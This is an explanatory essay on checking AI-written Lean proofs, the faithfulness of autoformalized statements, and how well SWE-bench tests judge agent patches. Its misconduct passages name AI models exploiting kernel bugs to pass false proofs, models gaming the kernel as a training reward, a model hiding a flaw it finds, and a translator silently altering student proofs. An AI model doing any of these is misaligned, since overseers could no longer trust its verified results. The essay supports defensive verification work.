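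This listing exposed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company was trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6 when it found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its definition in Lean. A proof can use the result of compiled code, which is much faster than having the kernel work through the calculation. Here the two results contradicted each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The check marks in the editor gave no warning, but the listing showed a fourth axiom recording that the theorem relied on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a first fix in about three hours and finished the repair in five days.

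### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

A listing is reliable only if nothing in the file has interfered with the program that prints it. Lean files can run their own programs during the check, which mathematicians use to add notation and tactics. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 essay by two specialists in formal methods, explains that such a program can also change what the word "theorem" does or alter files on the user's disk.

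A tool called comparator deals with this by separating the untrusted code from the final check. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement to prove. Comparator runs the submitted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports the resulting definitions, statements and terms as data that can't run code. It then checks that the exported statement matches the trusted one and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It also replays every step through the kernel.

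If the replay uses Lean's official kernel, a bug in that kernel can still let a false proof through. Other programmers have therefore written their own kernels. In slides from June, Lean (2026) lists nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn beside the official kernel, which is in C++. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. The developers of lean4lean wrote it in Lean itself so that they could prove parts of it correct. *Lean4Lean (2024)* reports that this work had already uncovered one soundness bug, an error that lets a false statement pass.

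### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive check by several mathematicians, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year closing it, eventually with Richard Taylor's help. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the corrected proof in Lean in eleven days. It has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, and is more than five times as long as Mathlib. Hales recalls that formalizing the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

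Anthropic's technical account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that people suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal. The agents divided the work into theorems and recorded which depended on which. Their reasoning was often wrong. On the last evening, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The agent that had approved it checked again and found that it had canceled a term on the wrong side of an equation and that the lemma was false. If nobody had noticed, agents might have lost hours trying to prove the lemma, but the kernel would not have accepted their attempts.

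That night the agents' platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, but it had not yet checked the whole argument. To save time, the platform had compiled each proof separately and assumed that the theorems used in that proof were true. Such checks would pass two theorems whose proofs each relied on the other. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as one project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had rested on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator replayed the proof through the official kernel, and nanoda also accepted every declaration.

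Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, tried to repeat the check. By his account in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), his first attempt, in a sandbox on his own machine, ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled. Anthropic says a clean build takes just under six hours on a machine of about that size. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem since the 1990s, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

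Few readers have a computer powerful enough to run the check themselves. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that this is basically an appeal to authority. That is a fair description for someone who hasn't run the check. But this authority is better than a referee's opinion, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check and expose a false report. Relying on it still doesn't give Friedman what he gets from studying a proof until he is convinced.

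A second project of this size found mistakes in published mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that wrote a 43.1-million-line Lean version in 24 days. Most of the problems were small, such as misprints and errors in tables, but 34 departures from the published record needed real work. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the faulty argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

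Human experts may accept a flawed proof because they expect the theorem to be true, as it was here. A kernel accepts only a valid proof, however plausible the theorem is, so the agents had to find an argument that worked. The kernel doesn't check whether the final statement defines all those groups correctly. Nine days later the company released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives the formal version's length as 16 million lines.

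### False proofs that passed

All of this depends on the kernels being sound. In early 2026, a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant with a similar type theory. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. A single provable falsehood makes a proof assistant useless against a dishonest author, who can use it to prove any other statement.

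The best-known case of Lean accepting an invalid proof involves the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that contained no `sorry` and passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of an obviously false statement and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

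skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from an account of the episode by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The kernel was missing a check on one complicated kind of definition. Lean's ordinary front end, which processes what authors type, did make that check, so only a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel could reach the bug. Comparator was affected because it replays proofs through the same kernel, and lean4lean was affected because its code for handling these definitions was translated from the official code. Nanoda made the missing check, but the older copy had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both that bug and the kernel's. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week earlier.

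De Moura concluded that the bug was a programming error and that Lean's underlying theory was sound. He also argued that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof needed a different bug in each. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had just become good enough to find this bug.

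More bugs followed. The table, drawn from the release notes for July 22, July 28 and August 21, shows which checkers each one affected.

| Fixed in 2026 | Where the fault was | Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | The kernel, when a hostile program ran in the same process | Official kernel | Comparator |
| July 28 | A missing check on definitions (the Collatz bug) | Official kernel, comparator, lean4lean | nanoda, though an older copy had a different bug |
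| August 21 | The kernel's record of which expressions it had found equal | Official kernel | nanoda |
| August 21 | The kernel's test of whether an expression is a statement | Official kernel, nanoda | lean4lean, the developers believe |
| August 21 | Memory management in Lean's runtime | Official kernel, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | nanoda |

AI models helped find several of these bugs. Patrick Hulin found the July 22 bug with GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the fault in the kernel's record of equal expressions with the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then used it to build two different false proofs. Each discovery led to a repair, so the kernel is probably sounder now than it was in the spring, but the same models are available to people who don't report the bugs they find.

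### How much do several kernels add?

Checking a proof with two kernels protects better against honest mistakes than against an agent that searches for bugs. Suppose each kernel accepts one in a thousand of the false proofs that people submit. If the kernels' faults were unrelated, both would accept only about one in a million, because an honest mistake would have to hit a bug in each kernel by accident. That estimate doesn't apply to an agent that can find a bug in each kernel and combine them, as happened in the Collatz "disproof".

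The kernels' faults aren't entirely unrelated either. One reason, according to the Lean specialist who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, is that Lean's type theory has no full mathematical definition apart from what the kernel accepts. Anyone writing a new kernel has to consult the official one on doubtful points, and may copy its mistakes. Even so, the faults in the table suggest that it helps to have several kernels. Nanoda shared only one of the last four, and lean4lean seems not to have had that one. A user who ran comparator and current versions of both nanoda and lean4lean would have caught a false proof that relied on any single fault in the table, though perhaps not one that combined several.

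Another approach is to prove that a kernel is correct. The lean4lean project is attempting this, but it doesn't yet cover the complicated definitions behind the Collatz bug. Breitner has written a tool that translates such definitions into simpler ones, which leaves less room for kernel bugs. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a proof checker with its own correctness proof. The Collatz bug was real, although Kumar had a commercial reason to make Lean look bad and released the "disproof" partly to publicize a company that uses Candle.

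According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese press report on Hales's essay, he sees great promise in AI-written formal proofs, but his main concern is how anyone could show that an AI used to scan or repair Lean's kernel had not left a hidden flaw in it. None of the 2026 repairs is known to contain one, and a person reviewed the Collatz fix before it went in. Review is a reasonable defense against a bad repair because the change is short and public, but it is much weaker against a model that finds a bug and doesn't mention it, since there is then no change to review. Having kernels written by different people and scanned with models from different companies would help with both problems, and I think this is the strongest argument for paying for more kernels.

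*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that its two authors have bet $256 on whether these defenses will hold. One of them, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, expects that within a year someone will post an AI-generated proof that passes comparator and that experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours to discover is wrong. The reasoning is that Lean's kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, so developers can use the result as a training reward, and models trained on rewards often learn to cheat. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models found the kernel bugs because someone asked them to look or while trying to earn such a reward.

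The other author, who writes and reviews Lean tools for a living, also expects models to cheat and more soundness bugs to appear, but bets that people will catch a false proof quickly. Comparator's exported file can't run code, so investigators can load it safely and examine it in many ways, and a proof that the kernel wrongly accepts tends to fail some other test. For instance, the faulty definition in the Collatz "disproof" produces an error when written as ordinary Lean code. This approach works best on short proofs. The same author considers a small exploit inside a huge file a serious worry, and the Fermat and classification proofs are both long enough to hide one.

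The kernel almost never accepts a proof that contains an ordinary mistake. A proof that passes comparator and a current version of nanoda, using only the standard axioms, is about as well checked as any output an agent can produce. Nobody has measured how often the kernel accepts invalid proofs from an agent that has learned to search for kernel bugs, and that rate could change with each new model.

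## Does the proved statement say what was meant?

A kernel checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, so someone also has to find out whether that statement is the right one. A formal statement is faithful if it agrees with the informal claim it is meant to express. Buzzard, writing on Xena, gives an unfaithful version of Fermat's Last Theorem that amounts to this:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
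```

The statement is false, although it looks right. It covers all natural numbers (∀ means "for all" and ℕ "natural numbers"), and Lean counts 0 as one of them, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean still compiles it, because compiling a statement only confirms that the symbols exist and fit together. No proof of it would compile, so an agent that tried to prove it would get stuck and might notice the mistake.

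An unfaithful statement that happens to be true gives no such warning. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K reaches a highest value somewhere in K. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included.) Here is the conclusion in Lean, followed by a version with the two quantifiers swapped:

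```lean
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

On the first line, a single point x has a value at least as high as every other point's. If the translator forgets to require that K is nonempty, this becomes false, since an empty set contains no x. On the second line, each y only needs some x with a value at least as high, and x can be y itself, so the line is true for any function on any set. For example, f(x) = x has no highest value on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but it satisfies the second line. Lean would accept a very short proof of that line under the name "extreme value theorem".

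Other mistranslations come from conventions in Lean's library, Mathlib. A Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. A textbook might claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, implying that every matrix in the set has an inverse. In a word-for-word Lean translation, the claim is false because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity.

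### How often do translated statements go wrong?

AI systems now do much of this translating, which researchers call autoformalization. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis, including the one about matrices. The best system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its Lean code compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed a test of faithfulness.

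The textbooks have no Lean versions to compare the outputs with, and different Lean statements can express the same claim. The test therefore uses two LLM judges from different companies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge grades how closely the Lean statement matches the textbook's on a scale from 0 to 10. An output passes if it compiles and both judges give it at least 9. To check the test, three people independently reviewed 59 outputs from another system, Aristotle. The test agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of them, or 91.5% (95% confidence interval 82% to 96%).

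That figure is weaker evidence about the false accept rate than it seems, because most of Aristotle's outputs were faithful. Of the 53 that compiled, the reviewers considered 47 faithful and six unfaithful. The judges accepted 46, made up of 44 of the faithful outputs and two of the unfaithful ones, though the reviewers split two to one over one of those two. Six cases are far too few to estimate f, but with a weaker translator, the same judges could let through many more mistakes.

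The same reviewers examined all 67 of the GPT-5.2 agent's outputs that compiled but failed the test. They confirmed 54 as mistranslations and judged the other 13 faithful, so at least 27% of the agent's compiled statements were wrong. One mistranslated statement should have required that a function map every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's condition never used the original loop, so it always held.

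With access to Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 produced more statements that passed the test, but also more that compiled and failed it. Without any tools, it produced 54 statements that compiled, and 45 of them passed. When it could read the error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. An error message shows the agent why a statement didn't compile, but the agent can fix the error by changing what the statement means.

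Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools and with one attempt each. About 95% of their outputs compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model. It rejected 54 outputs in total. Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then reviewed those rejections and classified only four as translation errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to false or ambiguous textbook statements, and the remaining seven to one of these two causes.

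The rule from the first section, applied to rejections, explains this. If p is the share of compiled outputs that are faithful, the chance that a rejected output is really wrong is

(1 − p)(1 − f) / ((1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t)).

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a rejection is right 79% of the time if the translator is faithful 70% of the time, but only 8% of the time if it is faithful 99% of the time. The judge is equally good in both cases, but the better translator makes so few errors that most rejections of its work are false alarms.

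The finding about the newer models has some weaknesses. Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations as well as GPT-6 Astra's, and on cases that people had already labeled, the two-model review missed about one error in six. Nobody checked the outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the overall error rate is unknown. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. But the evidence from nine cases doesn't depend on a reviewer, because GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation of a statement and rejected the other's, and Lean proved the two equivalent.

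### Translating a whole argument

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, someone has already fixed a correct formal statement, and an AI uses an informal proof as a guide to finding a formal proof of it. Any valid proof will do, and the kernel can check it. In the second, the AI has to translate the informal text itself, including its definitions, lemmas and reasoning. The result can show that the informal argument is right only if the translation is faithful, which the kernel can't check.

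One paper gives a small example of a true claim with a wrong proof. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and the proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a valid proof with the right factors. The Lean proof shows that the claim is true, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a check of the original argument.

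In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with real mistakes. Their system lets linear algebra students write proofs in ordinary language, translates each step into Lean and reports which steps it could verify. Experts reviewed every step from 23 study sessions and found that the system had translated 22 of the 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully (19%), compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct ones (2%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two matrices didn't match. The Lean version couldn't compile with the error in it, so the system corrected it, even though its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

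### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's October release contained many informal papers with Lean files beside them. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but readers could easily assume that each file verified its paper. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The paper claims a proof with no restriction on dimension, but the main theorem in the Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement. His impression is that some formalizations were unfinished when OpenAI decided to publish, and that the company released whatever it had.

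For the other 250 or so, someone still has to compare each Lean statement with its paper, compile the code and rule out tampering. Buzzard wrote in November that many of the papers had not yet been through all of these checks, though he had no reason to expect failures. Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts, objects to treating the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians had any chance to check the proofs. A Lean file answers that objection well if its statement matches the paper's, but the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

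### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository of Lean files for the proof, describes two formal theorems. The first is that, for a fluid filling all of space, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is a similar result for a fluid in a repeating box. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

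In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean code with OpenAI's written proof and found that the two differ. One difference is in an estimate of how smooth the solution of an auxiliary equation is. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input to control m derivatives of the solution, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and doesn't establish the paper's estimate.

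This mismatch is probably harmless. The input is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order, so the formal proof can use one more. The paper's argument for m + 4 is also short enough to check by hand. It splits the input into waves of frequency k. Solving the equation multiplies each wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by roughly |k|^m. Because the input has m + 4 controlled derivatives, the waves' amplitudes shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). The product is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−3, which has a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies, as the estimate requires.

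The other, larger mismatch is in the proof that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure using only the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it is proved differently. Neither bound follows easily from the other. The Lean proof is therefore no evidence for the printed bound or its proof, and a referee would have to check both in the usual way.

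None of this casts doubt on the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows it to be correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that a reader can't infer that it is right. Some coverage blurred this distinction. In Greece, Amprazis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI* that the discrepancies called the proof's validity into question. The distinction matters most to someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper, because the formal proof supports that lemma only if the Lean code contains the same one.

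A separate dispute is whether OpenAI solved the intended problem. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. This dispute is about whether the prize's own wording expressed what mathematicians wanted to know, and a translation can match that wording perfectly without settling it.

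### Who checks the translation?

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches an informal claim, because the only formal version of the claim it has is the translation being checked. A person or another language model has to make the comparison. In *ReForm* (2025), an LLM judges whether a Lean statement matches the original problem, and its verdict is part of the reward used to train the translating model. If the judge consistently overlooks some kind of mistake, training doesn't penalize the translating model for making it.

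Model judges appear to have failed badly in one large project this year. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Meta announced a translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users who then examined the results, looked at a book in which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements. He could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. This is one reader's account of one book, though he based it on reading the statements themselves.

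Human reviewers also make mistakes when judging whether a formal statement is faithful. In *Beyond Compilation*, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of the outputs that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and their Cohen's kappa was at most 0.27. The majority also judged two statements faithful despite errors that Lean could confirm. One of these statements was false because it omitted the condition a ≤ b.

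Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can faithfully formalize every mathematical text. Suppose a text defines a number as the least n for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. The definition makes sense only if such an n exists. No program can determine this for every equation, even with a device that can always tell whether a given program will stop. Lean won't necessarily reveal that n doesn't exist, because Mathlib gives the least element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. A translator can use that default and prove things about a number that doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem. This is true of a translator that must be right about every possible text, but we can infer little from it about error rates on ordinary papers, whose authors normally show that the objects they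 define exist.

How much a reader has to check varies widely. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check it in a minute, however long the proof is. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, the file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family.

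He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the classification's statement is right. The proof is better evidence against some mistakes than others. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the agents couldn't have proved it. But a definition loose enough to admit extra groups would make it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on the list.

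### Making mistranslations easier to find

Agreeing on the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof stops an agent from quietly replacing it with an easier one later, though the agreed statement can still be wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes how this worked in July for the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. After Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found with a language model's help, people formalized it in Lean and Isabelle within hours, using a version of the conjecture registered in advance.

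Short statements built from well-known definitions leave less to read. Human experts check Mathlib's definitions carefully, so a reader can usually rely on them and concentrate on how the statement combines them. But a library name may sound right and mean something slightly different, as with the inverse of a matrix. *AIProver* (2026), a system for translating research mathematics, instructs its model to use a library definition only if it exactly matches the property in the text, and otherwise to write the property out. That makes the statement longer but avoids a guess. A checklist also helps, such as the one in *CriticLean* (2025), which covers the range of each variable and conditions that authors leave unstated, such as that a divisor isn't zero. Checking the ranges would expose the zero in Buzzard's example.

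A reader can also test a definition by proving well-known facts about it. For example, the smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, is the only simple group with 7,920 elements. If Lean checks a proof that the group in the file is simple and has 7,920 elements, the group must be M₁₁. The reader then only has to read two short lemmas, rather than study how the file constructs the group.

Mohammad and Sheikh automate a similar idea for whole theorems. A model proposes test statements that should follow from the original claim and others that should not, and Lean tries to derive each one from the translation. For example, an upper bound for f on K follows in one step from the faithful extreme value theorem, but not from the swapped version. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful translations, compared with 63.3% for an LLM judge, and wrongly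 flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones.

These tests have a logical problem, however. A true statement follows from anything, and it is already a theorem that f has an upper bound on K, so the swapped version implies it too. The tests can distinguish the two versions only because Lean's automatic search gets 30 seconds and often can't prove the consequence from scratch. A stronger prover could therefore make the tests less informative, unless they also require the proof to actually use the translated statement. Zhang and colleagues added such a requirement when they used Lean to check whether two translations were equivalent. Their check certified 113 of 183 pairs, and the search failed to settle the rest.

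A model can translate a formal statement back into ordinary language for people who don't read Lean. In *LeanSide*, the model that does this is given the Lean code but not the student's proof, so it can't copy what the student wrote. Guo and colleagues report that the students, none of whom could write a Lean proof, agreed with experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. The students were judging single steps of their own work, which is easier than judging a research theorem. Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation may itself be unfaithful, and that comparing a whole argument this way is as hard as the original task. Back-translation is more useful for a short statement, but it can miss a mistake inside a definition. If a Lean file defines the group M₁₁ wrongly, the back-translation may still call that group M₁₁.

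## What does a passing test suite show?

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so developers judge an agent's code mainly by running tests. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 issues from 12 widely used Python projects, and from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that OpenAI curated. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard as of September 2025, more than half of them from companies.

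In each task, the agent gets a written issue and the project's code from before the fix, and returns a patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the patched code, which shows that the patch changed the behavior they check. The agent doesn't see these tests in advance. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the patch and must still pass, to check that the patch didn't break something else. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median task has 50 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so a single test often decides whether the issue counts as fixed.

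### How tests go wrong in both directions

Suppose a shop's website divides its products into pages, and this function works out the number of the last page:

```python
def last_page(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. A user reports in an issue that 25 items at 10 per page need three pages, but the function returns 2. The user also asks for a `ValueError`, Python's usual error for an unacceptable argument, if the page size is 0. An agent adds a check for 0 and changes the last line to `return items // per_page + 1`. The new test is `last_page(25, 10) == 3`, and the patch passes. But for 20 items the function now returns 3, and a customer who clicks the last page finds it empty. The old code correctly returned 2. No test uses a number of items that exactly fills the last page, so none catches the mistake.

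A correct patch can also fail the tests. Suppose a second agent rounds up correctly and raises a `ValueError` with the message "page size must be positive". If the developers' patch used the message "per_page must be at least 1" and a test checks for that exact message, the second agent's patch fails, even though the issue didn't specify a message.

Both problems occur in SWE-bench Verified. One task is to make Django, a web framework, pass a database password through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. The test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so a patch without the conversion can still pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) found 25 such patches by leading agents. In another task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function returned a threshold above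 1, which is impossible for a probability, and suggested capping it at 1. The maintainers replaced the value with infinity instead, and their tests check for infinity, so an agent that follows the user's suggestion fails.

Software developers set coverage targets for tests, as chip engineers do, but these wouldn't have helped with `last_page`, because the test already runs the faulty line. Tests can also miss code that a change affects. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed how one Django function encodes special characters but didn't update a second function that decodes them. The developers' tests checked only the first function.

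### How many passing patches are wrong?

Estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong on SWE-bench Verified range from about 1% to more than 30%, depending mostly on how hard the researchers looked for faults. An early study, PatchDiff, took 877 passing patches from three systems and ran all the developers' available tests on them, instead of only those the benchmark selects. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed, according to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Another early project, UTBoost, had an LLM write extra tests. Yu and colleagues found that these tests rejected only 105 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard.

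Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests further and rejected 2,184 of the same patches (19.8%). Their system first has an LLM write tests that reach the code affected by the developers' patch. The system then writes wrong versions of the patch that still pass, and adds tests to catch them. Adding tests for lines that no test had reached raised the number of tasks with at least one newly rejected patch from 190 to 198, and adding tests for the deliberately wrong versions raised it to 251. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 rejections to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

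The strengthened tests could also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests checked incidental details of the developers' patch. They rewrote or removed those tests before calculating the final figures. Without those 53 tasks, the strengthened tests would still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total.

Ma and colleagues published the highest estimate in September. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a patch for each of the 500 tasks, and 425 passed. For each passing patch, an LLM auditor tried to write a new test that the developers' patch would pass and Claude's would fail. It succeeded for 134, or 31.5% of the passing patches. (The paper gives 26.8%, the share of all 500 tasks.) On 242 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the fixes are about ten times as long, the auditor succeeded for nearly three quarters of the passing patches.

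The exact figure for SWE-bench Verified is a little uncertain. Ma and colleagues write in an appendix that they had not run this audit, but their main results and list of completed runs both include it. In the same paper, a similar audit of patches that Claude wrote after drafting its own requirements overturned 122 of 421 (29%).

### Does a different patch have to be wrong?

These audits use the developers' patch as ground truth, but that patch may do things that nobody asked for. For example, the developers' version of `last_page` might raise an error for a negative number of items, while the agent's returns 0. A test can detect the difference, but the issue doesn't specify which behavior is correct.

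PatchDiff shows how common such cases are. Besides running the developers' tests, it generated new ones and found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' patch on some input. A patch that differs isn't necessarily wrong, though Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% as the share of incorrect patches. The PatchDiff researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 wrong and four right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. If that sample is typical, between 8% and 28% of all 877 patches both differed and were wrong.

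The auditor in Ma and colleagues' study had the stricter task of discarding any test of something the issue didn't require. But the auditor is a language model making a judgment that people often couldn't make, so the 134 overturned patches probably include some acceptable ones.

Even so, the tests seem to miss many wrong patches. Suppose all 75 patches that failed the original tests were wrong. If the 134 overturned patches were wrong too, the tests accepted 134 of 209 wrong patches, a false accept rate of 64%. If only 38 of the 134 were wrong, the share that PatchDiff's inspectors could confirm, the rate would be 34%. A passing patch would be right about 68% of the time in the first case and 91% in the second. Most passing patches would be right despite these false accept rates because Claude solved most of the tasks correctly.

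To avoid penalizing harmless differences, Li and colleagues kept a new test only if it still passed after they rewrote the developers' patch without changing its behavior. An LLM also screened the tests for incidental details. The remaining tests lowered the top ten agents' scores by 4.2% to 9.0%, a smaller effect than Yu and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues added tests to only 211 tasks. The original suites still had many gaps. In 77% of tasks, Li and colleagues could change the behavior of the developers' fix without failing any of the original tests.

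There is less evidence on how often tests reject correct patches. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of 300 SWE-bench tasks that found 10% of the issues lacked information a solver needed, such as a required name or an exact string. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found similar problems, but it had picked tasks that models solved inconsistently, so the audit can't show how common these problems are overall. Tests that agents write for themselves do worse. In Lu, Wang and colleagues' *SWEPATCHTEST* (2026), the top-ranked agent's tests accepted only half of the patches that passed the official tests.

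Human review doesn't fully settle whether a patch is correct either. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments per patch. All five judgments agreed on only 118 patches. The reviewers didn't maintain the projects, so they knew less than a maintainer would about what each project needed.

### Does a proof about the program close the gap?

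A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. It needs a specification, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets a developer write one at the top of the function:

```dafny
method LastPage(items: int, perPage: int) returns (last: int)
  requires items >= 0 && perPage > 0
  ensures items <= last * perPage
  ensures (last - 1) * perPage < items
```

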